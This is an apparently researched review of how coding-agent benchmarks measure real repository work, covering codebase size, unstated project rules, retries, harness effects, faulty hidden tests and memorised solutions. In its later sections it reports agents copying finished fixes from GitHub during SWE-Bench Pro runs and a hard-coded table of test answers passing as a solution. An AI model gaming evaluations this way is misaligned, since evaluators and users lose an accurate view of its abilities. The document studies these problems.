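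*WitnessGym* (2026) found that agents had more trouble writing a test that exposes a bug when the bug had a longer execution context, meaning that more of the program was involved in reaching it. In one experiment, all 400 bugs were of the same type, a reversed condition. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 80% of the bugs with short execution contexts and 52% of those with long ones. The success rate of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 36 percentage points lower on the bugs with long contexts. The agents were given the execution context in these runs, so the difficulty was not just in finding the code. They also had to work out more intermediate steps and setup to trigger the bug.

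Larger codebases did not seem to make tasks harder in *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to measure the effect of codebase size. It tested six models on 8,000 tasks at four levels, from codebases of 10,000–100,000 tokens to those of 500,000–1 million. Average comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every level, and several models did slightly better at the largest size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger projects had better documentation and clearer divisions between their parts.

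This doesn't show that size is harmless, because the tasks differed at each level. The comprehension score averages five measures, none of which checks whether the finished code works. One of them, for example, multiplies the share of available tools the agent used by the share of its tool calls that succeeded.

The projects are also artificial and fairly small. *LoCoBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same team, generated them from written specifications. The largest has about 41,000 lines, less than a tenth the size of the average SWE-bench codebase. A better test of the effect of codebase size would give agents the same task in the same project, with and without a large amount of unrelated working code.

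### Rules the task doesn't mention

Established projects have rules for contributors that task descriptions rarely repeat. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 160 such rules in six Python projects and checked whether agents followed them in 121 tasks.

Some of the rules are written down in the repository. The contribution guide for Jinja, a library for filling in templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. Qwen 3.5 Flash added a feature to Jinja, wrote tests for it and updated the documentation. The code passed all 171 functional checks, but the model didn't add the changelog entry.

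Other rules are visible only in the code. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before processing them. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process text in chunks, it left out this repair. The change passed all 18 functional checks, but it would mishandle text that the old code could process.

On average, the three models in the study followed 43–52% of the rules that the task description didn't state. They followed 88–96% of the rules about how the program behaves, whether stated or not, but only 25–34% of those about tests, documentation, changelogs and style. These are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

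These rules make the full job harder without lowering the benchmark score much, because hidden tests mainly check behaviour. DeepSeek passed the functional tests on 59.5% of tasks, but it both passed them and followed every applicable rule on only 3.3%. An ordinary pass rate can therefore greatly overstate how close an agent's work is to finished, which counts against the transfer claim.

He and colleagues also generated a guide to each project's rules. With the guide, the models followed 50–61% of the unstated rules. Their pass rate on the functional tests was also 6 to 9 percentage points higher, but this gain could be due to chance.

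Projects also differ in how they handle agents' pull requests. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared pull requests by agents and humans in the same 280 public repositories. The rejection rate and the time until someone accepted or closed a pull request both varied more between repositories for agents than for humans. For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average was longer than in an average one by a factor of about 2.8 for agents and 2.2 for humans. A long wait could reflect a busy maintainer as easily as a hard task, so long waits aren't evidence that agents' code fails more often in those repositories.

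### Changes that span several services

The extra microservices in jakozaur's prediction give an agent more chances to fail. An agent with a 95% chance of tracing each service correctly would get all 50 services right only about 8% of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent.

The services may also depend on one another. *CrossSWE* (2026) collects 171 real changes that require edits in more than one repository. One involves oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which directs web traffic. If a developer updates only one program, the two no longer communicate correctly, or they mishandle login cookies. An agent that tests each program separately could miss these errors.

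Agents get moderate scores on tasks that span several repositories or many files. *WideSWE* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the tests pass in every repository that needed a change, and in one of its comparisons, agents solved 32% to 45% of bug fixes and new features. On *SWE-Bench ProMax*, where agents reorganise existing code across an average of 11.4 files, the best model solved 41.2%. Neither benchmark includes a matching task without the existing code, so these scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from that code. They are still relevant to the transfer claim, because a score on small, single-repository tasks could make an agent seem more useful for this kind of work than it is.

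### Messy code and slow tests

Old code often has very long functions, duplicated logic and unclear names, which slow human programmers down. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made a clean and a messy version of each of six repositories, with the same behavior and dependencies. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in both versions.

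The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones. In the clean code, it used about 7% fewer input tokens and made 34% fewer returns to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for improving code quality, so the similar pass rates go against their employer's interest.

Scores above 90% leave limited room for clean code to help, and harder tasks might show a larger difference. The cost results varied widely. In one pair, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines each, and the clean version split them into short, named ones. The agent used 35% fewer input tokens on the clean version because it could search for the exact function it needed. On a different task, the clean version cost 8% more because the cleanup left the main code unchanged and added functions around it.

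The two versions of each repository had essentially the same tests, so the study doesn't show the effect of missing or slow tests. Missing tests probably make the task harder, since ready-made test files greatly raised GLM-5.1's pass rate in ICAE-Bench. Slow tests, such as opshin's full suite, limit how often an agent can check its work, but none of these experiments varied test speed.

### Constraint decay

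Real projects also restrict how a programmer can build something. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured how agents perform when they have to build the same program under more and more of these restrictions.

The program was always the server for a small publishing site with articles, comments and user profiles. The instructions defined its 19 operations exactly, and every version faced the same 291 automatic checks. The agents started from an empty folder and always had to use a particular web framework. The researchers then added up to three more requirements:

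- **Architecture:** the agent had to divide the code into four layers, such as one for handling requests and one for accessing data, and each layer could depend only on those below it.
- **Database:** the agent had to store the data in either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- **Object-relational mapper (ORM):** the agent had to use a particular library that lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects.

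The 80 tasks covered ten combinations of these requirements in each of eight frameworks. Separate tests checked whether the agents had followed the requirements, and a run that broke any of them scored zero.

Among the eight combinations of model and harness that did reasonably well without extra requirements, the average share of checks passed fell from about 78% to 49% when all three requirements applied, a decline Dente and colleagues call "constraint decay". The results were almost the same when the researchers ignored structural violations, so the decline came almost entirely from programs working less well, rather than from working programs with the wrong structure.

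The database requirement lowered scores the most. The researchers compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by an average of 19.3 percentage points, SQLite by 14.3 and the architecture by 9.1. Requiring the ORM lowered it by 1.5 points or less.

Part of this decline comes from extra work. When a database is required, an agent has to design tables, connect to the database and write correct queries, instead of keeping the articles in the program's memory. The study therefore shows that agents struggle with more demanding jobs, but not that the rules themselves are harmful. One result suggests that a rule can help. GPT-5.2 passed 27.1% of the checks with the architecture and PostgreSQL requirements, and 48.0% when it also had to use an ORM, though each figure comes from only 12 runs. Dente and colleagues think the ORM made the intended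 way of accessing data clearer.

The framework also made a large difference. These are the average shares of checks passed by GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-235B, each in two harnesses, across all levels of requirements.

| Framework | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Express | 51.4% |
| Koa | 50.7% |
| Flask | 49.3% |
| aiohttp | 38.4% |
| Fastify | 31.7% |
| Django | 25.4% |
| FastAPI | 24.2% |
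| Hono | 18.5% |

Express, Koa and Flask are minimal frameworks in which the programmer specifies most of the application's behavior in code. Django and FastAPI do more automatically, based on conventions that the programmer has to know. For example, FastAPI checks incoming data against the types declared in the code.

Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the model and the harness. With Django, GPT-5-mini passed 66.5% of the checks in the OpenHands harness, while Qwen3-235B passed about 2% or less in either harness. With FastAPI, Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63.1% in one harness and 28.9% in the other. None of these models is current, so these results may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

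### Choosing a framework and joining one

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes constraint decay as a challenge to the premise that more architectural structure always helps. Constraint decay is evidence against the belief that a framework makes any job easier, but it doesn't contradict ndriscoll's prediction, which was about a codebase where someone had already set up the framework.

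An agent that starts a Django project has to configure it, connect the database and put each file where Django expects it. An agent that joins a working Django project can leave most of that alone. Similarly, Dente and colleagues suspect that agents did badly with the Hono framework because it needs an adapter to run on Node.js, the system used in the study. An existing Hono project would already have that adapter. But an agent that joins a project still has to write code that follows the framework's conventions.

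Dente and colleagues also tested agents in existing projects. They took five working versions of the publishing server, all with a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and removed features such as comments or profiles. In 20 tasks, agents had to restore the missing features. The table compares the share of attempts that passed completely with the share when agents started from an empty folder.

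| Model and harness | Empty folder, framework only | Empty folder, all requirements | Existing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 25.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 45.8% | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 45.8% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 58.3% | 25.0% | 46.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 41.7% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
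| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 58.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Dente and colleagues point to the low scores in existing projects as evidence that the difficulty isn't limited to new programs. But all seven combinations did better in the existing projects than in an empty folder with all the requirements, as one would expect if existing structure leaves an agent less to create.

The comparison doesn't establish that, because replacing one or a few features is a smaller job than writing the whole server, and the mix of frameworks differed. A fair test would have agents write the comments feature twice, once inside the finished server and once as a small standalone program, and run the same checks on both.

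### Which conditions favour which prediction

Ndriscoll's prediction should hold under the conditions in the first column, and jakozaur's under those in the second. Researchers have tested only some of these conditions.

| Existing code should help | Existing code should hurt | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar code is nearby | Nothing similar exists, or it is far away | Partly. Agents copy nearby code, but an example barely changed o3-mini's scores on ordinary web services. |
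| Conventions are consistent | Conventions conflict | Partly. Zhu and colleagues tested which convention agents follow, not whether conflicts cause failures. |
| Names and imports lead to the relevant code | The relevant code is scattered or hard to trace | Yes. Solved issues fell by 17 points in RepoMirage. |
| The framework and database are already set up | The agent has to set them up | Partly. Setting them up is costly, but there is no fair comparison with joining a project. |
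| Relevant tests exist and run quickly | Tests are slow or missing | Partly. Ready-made tests helped in new programs, but the effect of speed is untested. |
| The change is small and local | The change spans many files or services | Not fairly. The available scores come from different jobs. |

A large codebase can make the task easier in some ways and harder in others. A company with 200 services is more likely than one with five to have a good example of tracing somewhere, but it is also more likely to have three incompatible ones. Size is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will find the job easier. Better predictors would be whether the service next to the one being changed already has working tracing, and whether the agent can run a test that shows a trace passing between them.

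## How much do retries and feedback change the result?

Hobofan's comment about OTelBench blamed the benchmark's one-shot format for the low scores, then described repositories full of examples. The number of attempts and the amount of existing code are separate factors, because a tester could give a model ten attempts at a task with no existing code, or one attempt inside a huge repository. To measure how the one-attempt rule affects scores, the tester has to keep the surrounding code the same and change only the number of attempts or the amount of feedback.

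Quesma ran every model three times on every OTelBench task, which allows part of this comparison. On Hacker News, a commenter named winton asked whether three or four tries with Claude Opus 4.5 would get the job done. Stared, one of the benchmark's authors, answered that "these are no random dice rolls". According to stared, models solve some tasks on every run and a few occasionally, but never solve most of them.

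### How pass@k works

The statistic for this question is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Evaluators usually make n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and count the number that pass, c. The standard estimate for that task is:

`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts all possible groups of k attempts from the n, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. Dividing the number of all-failure groups by the total number of groups gives the share with no success, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share with at least one. The evaluator then averages the result over all tasks.

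Suppose a model passes one of three attempts. One of the three possible pairs of attempts contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Pass@1 is 33% and pass@3 is 100%. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the estimator along with HumanEval, explain that treating the observed pass rate as the model's true chance of passing gives answers that are too low on average. In this example, that method gives a pass@2 of 1 − (2/3)^2, or 56%.

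### Three tries at OTelBench

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 29% of its attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 29% chance of passing, the model would solve about 64% of the tasks within three tries (1 − 0.71^3). If it instead always passed the same 29% of tasks and always failed the rest, it would stay at 29% however many tries it had.

Quesma's task-by-task results put the models much nearer the second case.

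| Model | One try | Three tries, if every attempt had the same independent chance | Three tries, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 64% | 30–43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 16% | 41% | 22% |
| GLM-4.7 | 13% | 34% | 26% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is a range because it comes from combining several of Quesma's tables. Quesma's ranking implies 20 passes, and with three attempts per task, the model must have solved at least seven tasks to get that many. It solved at most ten of the 23 tasks, because nine were not solved by any model, three were solved only by GLM-4.7 or GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed all three attempts at another, a Go task that required both tracing and logging.

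With three tries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from an expected five finished tasks to eight, and GLM-4.7 went from three to six. But even the best of these models left more than half of the tasks unsolved.

Stared's remark is therefore right about individual models, but not quite right about all 14 models together. Quesma's task list shows that 14 of the 23 tasks were solved by at least one model. However, four of those tasks were solved only once in 42 attempts, and one of the nine unsolved tasks had the broken environment.

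Luck had little effect on which models passed the Go task that asked only for tracing. Overall, 55% of attempts passed. Quesma lists seven models that passed all three times and five that failed all three times, which leaves two with mixed results. If every attempt had had the same 55% chance of passing, only about four of the 14 models would have gotten the same result all three times.

Retries often fail because the model repeats a habit that doesn't suit the task. Quesma's *Go Workflow Tracing* describes a task that allows at most six spans, the recorded steps of a trace. All 42 attempts failed, and models typically produced 11 or more spans because they also recorded minor internal operations.

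Switching models can help more than retrying with the same one. Claude Opus 4.5 never passed the Go task with tracing and logging, but GPT-5.2 passed it every time. The higher-ranked model isn't always the better one to switch to. GLM-4.7 solved three tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed, while GPT-5.2-Codex, which ranked higher, solved none that Sonnet missed.

Three failed attempts are too few to prove that a model can't do a task. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail three in a row about half the time. Models would probably solve some of the tasks in the "never solved" group if given ten or twenty tries, but someone would have to notice which try had worked.

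### Somebody has to pick the good attempt

A high pass@k only helps if someone can recognise the successful attempt. On a benchmark, the hidden tests identify it. At work, an engineer who asks for three versions of a change may find that all three compile. Picking one at random gives the same success rate as a single try.

Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S, a version of their model with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one try. When it wrote 100 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the solution to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running any tests, solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

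A human reviewer can replace the tests, but this takes more of the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's OTelBench attempts one at a time, judges each correctly, and stops at the first good one for each task. With one attempt per task, the reviewer reads 23 changes and gets five that work. With up to three attempts per task, the reviewer reads 57 on average and gets eight. The extra attempts cost little to run, since Quesma paid $68.82 for all 69 of Sonnet's runs, but the reviewer has to read 34 more changes to gain three that work. The extra attempts look much more worthwhile if the project has a test that detects broken traces automatically.

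People who can't check every attempt may care more about consistency. Grafana Labs' *Introducing o11y-bench* describes a benchmark for agents that work with monitoring data, in which 29 model variants made three attempts at each of 63 tasks. Different models led depending on whether Grafana Labs averaged the three runs or counted a task as solved after one success. It ranked the models primarily by the average.

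OTelBench shows a similar reversal under a stricter measure, the share of tasks that a model passes on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight tasks at least once but only two every time, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved five at least once and three every time. On these numbers, an engineer with good tests should prefer Sonnet. One who plans to accept the first answer on a familiar kind of task might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2-Codex, though a one-task difference is weak evidence.

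Brand and Denain recommend tracking the success rate of a single run, because it is closer to what people experience in tools such as Claude Code. But METR found, when maintainers reviewed agents' code, that passing the tests doesn't make a change acceptable.

### Feedback instead of a fresh start

Unlike a blind retry, a retry with feedback gives the model information about its mistake. In the Go task with too many spans, the failed test reported 11 spans and a limit of six. A user who opened the trace could point this out in a sentence. It seems likely that some of the 42 failed attempts would have passed after one such comment, but Quesma's runs didn't include this kind of feedback.

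*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short programming problems with nine combinations of compiler messages, results from running the code, and written comments. GPT-4o wrote the comments in place of a human, at different levels of expertise. The benefit varied a lot with the kind of feedback, and weaker models with enough feedback could beat the strongest models' single attempts. The models that needed the fewest rounds didn't always solve the most problems in the end, so a ranking by first attempts can differ from a ranking by results after several rounds of feedback.

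This supports the view that one-shot scores understate how useful assistants are in practice. But long conversations can also make results worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed gradually over a conversation. Across 15 models, the average score was 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once.

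The models did almost as well as before when they got all the pieces in one message, so the splitting itself didn't cause the drop. In the conversations, they tended to guess at missing details, write a full solution too early, and stick with it even after later messages contradicted it. The models mainly became less reliable. A model's best conversations were only somewhat worse than its best single replies, but the gap between its good and bad runs grew much wider.

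Those models date from early 2025 or before, and their tasks had no repository. In the newer SWE-INTERACT results, success fell by about half when a simulated user disclosed the requirements gradually, which suggests that the problem persists. When a conversation with an assistant has gone wrong, an engineer may do better to start a new one, with everything learned so far in the first message, than to send another correction.

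The two experiments are compatible because the feedback in ConvCodeWorld corrects an answer, while the simulated user in the experiment by Laban and colleagues supplies missing requirements. Real work involves both, but neither study measured how much of each. Working with a person could therefore improve or worsen the result, probably depending on how well that person explains the job at the start.

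### Eight hours with a human partner

Benatkin, another Hacker News commenter, wanted Quesma to measure how much faster a person could do the OTelBench tasks by going back and forth with an agent than alone. Quesma hasn't published such a test. The nearest recent experiment is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November that compares people using two different models.

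METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Both groups had an assistant and a human in the loop, so this figure measures only the advantage of one assistant over another.

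The speed-up also measures time, so it can be large even when the results differ little. In a hypothetical case, the Opus 4.6 group cuts a script's running time from one hour to 22 minutes in 4.4 hours of work, then needs the rest of the day to reach 20 minutes. If the Fable 5 group reaches 20 minutes in 4.4 hours, its speed-up is 1.8, though its script is only two minutes faster at that point. Optimisation work often slows down like this because people find the easy improvements first.

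The task differs from ordinary repository work. Its goal is to improve a single number, the runtime, and a participant can run the script after each change to see whether it improved. That makes it much easier to choose between attempts, so retries help more here than in work where mistakes are hard to see. An engineer who adds tracing to a service, for example, has no such number to show that two user actions ended up in one trace. Runtime also doesn't measure whether the new code follows a project's conventions or whether the maintainers would want it.

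METR's design would be easier to apply to repository work than its result. Researchers could give two groups the same tracing job in the same codebase, let one group correct the agent while the other could only submit the agent's first answer, and have the same reviewers judge both. That would isolate the effect of feedback, which the pilot wasn't meant to do.

### The same model in another harness

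Changing the harness can change a score even when the model, the task and the surrounding code stay the same. One example comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on HAL, Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents. The agent gets the code behind a published scientific paper and has to run it and reproduce the results.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.5's score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.78% | $87.16 |
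| CORE-Agent | 42.22% | $168.99 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 33.33% | $127.41 |

The first row comes from HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5* and the other two from *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. HAL lists them as separate entries, so the model's settings may also have differed. Still, the score more than doubled between the worst harness and the best, and the best was also the cheapest. An engineer who had seen only the 33% score would have badly underestimated what the model could do in Claude Code.

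This effect is larger than Shi and colleagues usually found, but Brand and Denain give other large examples from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 23% in the SWE-Agent harness and 33.2% in Agentless, another harness. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model in Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with its own setup.

Some of these differences come from the tools. SWE-Agent, for example, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often couldn't call the tools correctly, and each such failure counted as an unsolved task. A model trained to use one harness may score poorly in another, even if it understands the code equally well in both.

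A harness can also make several attempts within what is reported as one. Agentless writes several candidate fixes and automatically selects one, so its score already includes some of the benefit of retrying. Two models with the same "one-attempt" score may have made very different numbers of attempts.

The harness also makes the stories from Hacker News harder to interpret. Quesma ran OTelBench with Terminus-2 by default, though anyone can run it in Claude Code or Codex instead. Derfurth used Claude Code, so the harness, wrapper and documentation may all have contributed to a better result than OTelBench would suggest.

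## Do faulty tests and memorised code distort repository scores?

A repository score can be wrong even when the harness works well and the model gets a fair number of attempts. Hidden tests reject some correct changes, which makes a benchmark understate what a model can do. They also accept some wrong changes, and a model can pass a task because it saw the solution in training. Both of these problems make the benchmark overstate the model's ability.

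### How correct code fails and wrong code passes

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tasks whose tests require things the instructions don't mention. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types programmers have declared. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a new function from the original developer's solution, but the instructions never give that name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests can check its work. The other task, from the maths library SymPy, describes one bug, but the tests check all three bugs fixed in the original pull request.

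An instruction can also contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, where the instruction specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instruction will fail.

Weak tests have the opposite effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache to Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.

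*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches were for issues whose text or comments contained a solution. Such hints make the tasks easier, but Brand and Denain don't consider them a flaw, because real bug reports often suggest a fix.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

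The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5–10% after checking 40 of the tasks that five leading systems all failed. Epoch AI, which published their estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's audit was much better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. If a test is so weak that almost any code passes, o3 would have passed it every time, and the task would not have been among the 138 it examined.

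If no model could solve the 82 or so faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents and tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have memorised the solutions.

OpenAI found signs of memorisation in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Remembering the parameter made up for the unfair test, so the score looks right if the model can fix the bug. But the same model could easily fail an equally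 unfair test in a private repository.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed to be harder and less affected by memorised code. Its average solution changes 107 lines across four files. To prevent unfair failures, people rewrote the issues, added lists of requirements and, where relevant, named the functions the tests call. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories.

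The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews:

- Agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
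- Five software engineers reviewed each task and settled disagreements through further investigation. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that checked too little. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

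The agents had access to the repository so they could tell ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code often resolves, from information that is really missing. This matters for the context claim because an instruction that leaves out the ID format can be fair in a repository, where similar functions show it, but unfair in an empty folder. The model could also find OTelBench's unstated service names in the code.

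A model could not infer from pylint's code that a developer would later choose the name `get_annotation`. A benchmark with many tasks that depend on such names will understate how useful surrounding code is. It will also understate how useful the model is, since few engineers would reject a good fix over the name of a new function.

The engineers formed their first judgement from the instruction, the tests and the original fix. They may therefore have counted some gaps that the rest of the repository would have filled, which could explain part of the difference between 249 and 200. OpenAI instead attributes the difference to cautious labelling by the agents.

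### What could an 80% score mean?

The audit sets limits on the best model's possible score on the sound tasks but doesn't show the exact score. For example, a model might pass 803 tasks in a set of 1,000 where 300 are broken.

- At worst, the model passed all 300 broken tasks. It then passed 503 of the 700 sound ones, or about 72%.
- At best, it passed all 700 sound tasks and 103 broken ones. Its pass rate on sound tasks is then 100%.

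The true figure could be between 72% and 100%. The lower limit is 73% using the agents' count of broken tasks and 70% using the engineers' count.

The same calculation for the earlier score of 23.3% gives a range of 0% to 33%. The later model's lowest possible score is more than twice the earlier model's highest, so faulty tasks can't explain the improvement over those eight months.

The later model must also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and those passes made up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little probably account for some of them, but such tests were the main fault in at most 9.4% of all tasks. Some of the broken tasks were evidently still solvable.

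These limits assume that the model wrote the fixes itself, but agents with internet access can sometimes download the finished fix. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss equal to about 16 percentage points on the whole benchmark. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models copied answers from the projects' histories. If the 80.3% score includes copied fixes, the true success rate on sound tasks could be below 72%.

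### What happened after the repairs

Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. Most of them work at Scale AI, which developed the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. When one engineer rewrote an instruction, a second who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote code from the new text. They kept the rewrite only if that code passed the hidden tests. The new version, released in September 2026, has 642 tasks.

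Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 original tasks (66%). Not all of these were necessarily broken, since 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example so that a script ran just the relevant tests. The main fault in 403 of the 480 tasks was of a kind that makes correct code fail, such as an unstated requirement or a defective grading script. Only 56 had a main fault that makes the task too easy.

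Scores on the repaired tasks are close to the top of the 72–100% range. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Newer models account for some of the rise, but older models also scored higher on the repaired tasks. Morph lists developers' results on the original tasks for several of the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 64.6% on the original tasks to 95.5% on the repaired ones, Claude Sonnet 5's from 63.2% to 93.2%, and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 64.8% to 87.2%.

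Discarding bad tasks can't fully explain gains this large. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 74%. The rest of the gain must come from the repairs or from differences in harness and settings, and nobody has separated these effects.

Some repairs clearly changed the results. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac, and agents reported `Sample.app` where the test required `Sample`. No system had solved the task before the repair, which added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. All five systems in that comparison solved it afterwards.

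The 99.4% may be a little too high. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that the tests would still accept a wrong solution on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One wrong solution was a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. Claude Opus 5's passing solutions could therefore contain subtler mistakes, though this doesn't mean that it submitted anything like that table.

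### Do the models remember the fixes?

The repaired benchmark blocks downloads, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. To test for memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django's login code after seeing a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from an astronomy library word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of another Django fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

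GPT-5 had access to the answers while it questioned the models, so its questions could have given some answers away. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples show convincingly that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect of memorisation by disguising the repositories. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the bug. For example, the Django class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. These changes preserved the programs' behaviour, including the bug.

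| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini's 14-point drop is probably larger than it would be on all 500 tasks, because it was measured only on the 300 with the strongest signs of memorisation. For the other three models, renaming lowered scores the most of the four changes, while rewording the issue barely affected them.

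A drop could also mean that the disguise made the code harder to understand. For example, `LedgerSuite` is a less sensible name than `QuerySet` for a set of database results. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

That result supports the memory explanation, but it is based on only 19 solved tasks. If the disguise had cut the score by the same proportion as on SWE-benchVerified, the model would have lost four or five of them, a drop that is hard to distinguish from chance. Some of the 6 to 14 points may therefore be due to worse names rather than the model failing to recognise memorised code.

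There is also evidence against outright copying from memory. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark built from public projects, compared agents' passing solutions with the originals on refactoring and test-writing tasks and found little resemblance. A model can still benefit from knowing where things are in a project, even if it writes the fix itself.

Memorised code can also raise scores on tasks that start from an empty folder. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents rebuild public projects from a specification. The researchers measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each solution also appeared in the original code. That share was more than half on 24–30 tasks for each of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on no tasks for eight other models.

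### Famous repositories and private ones

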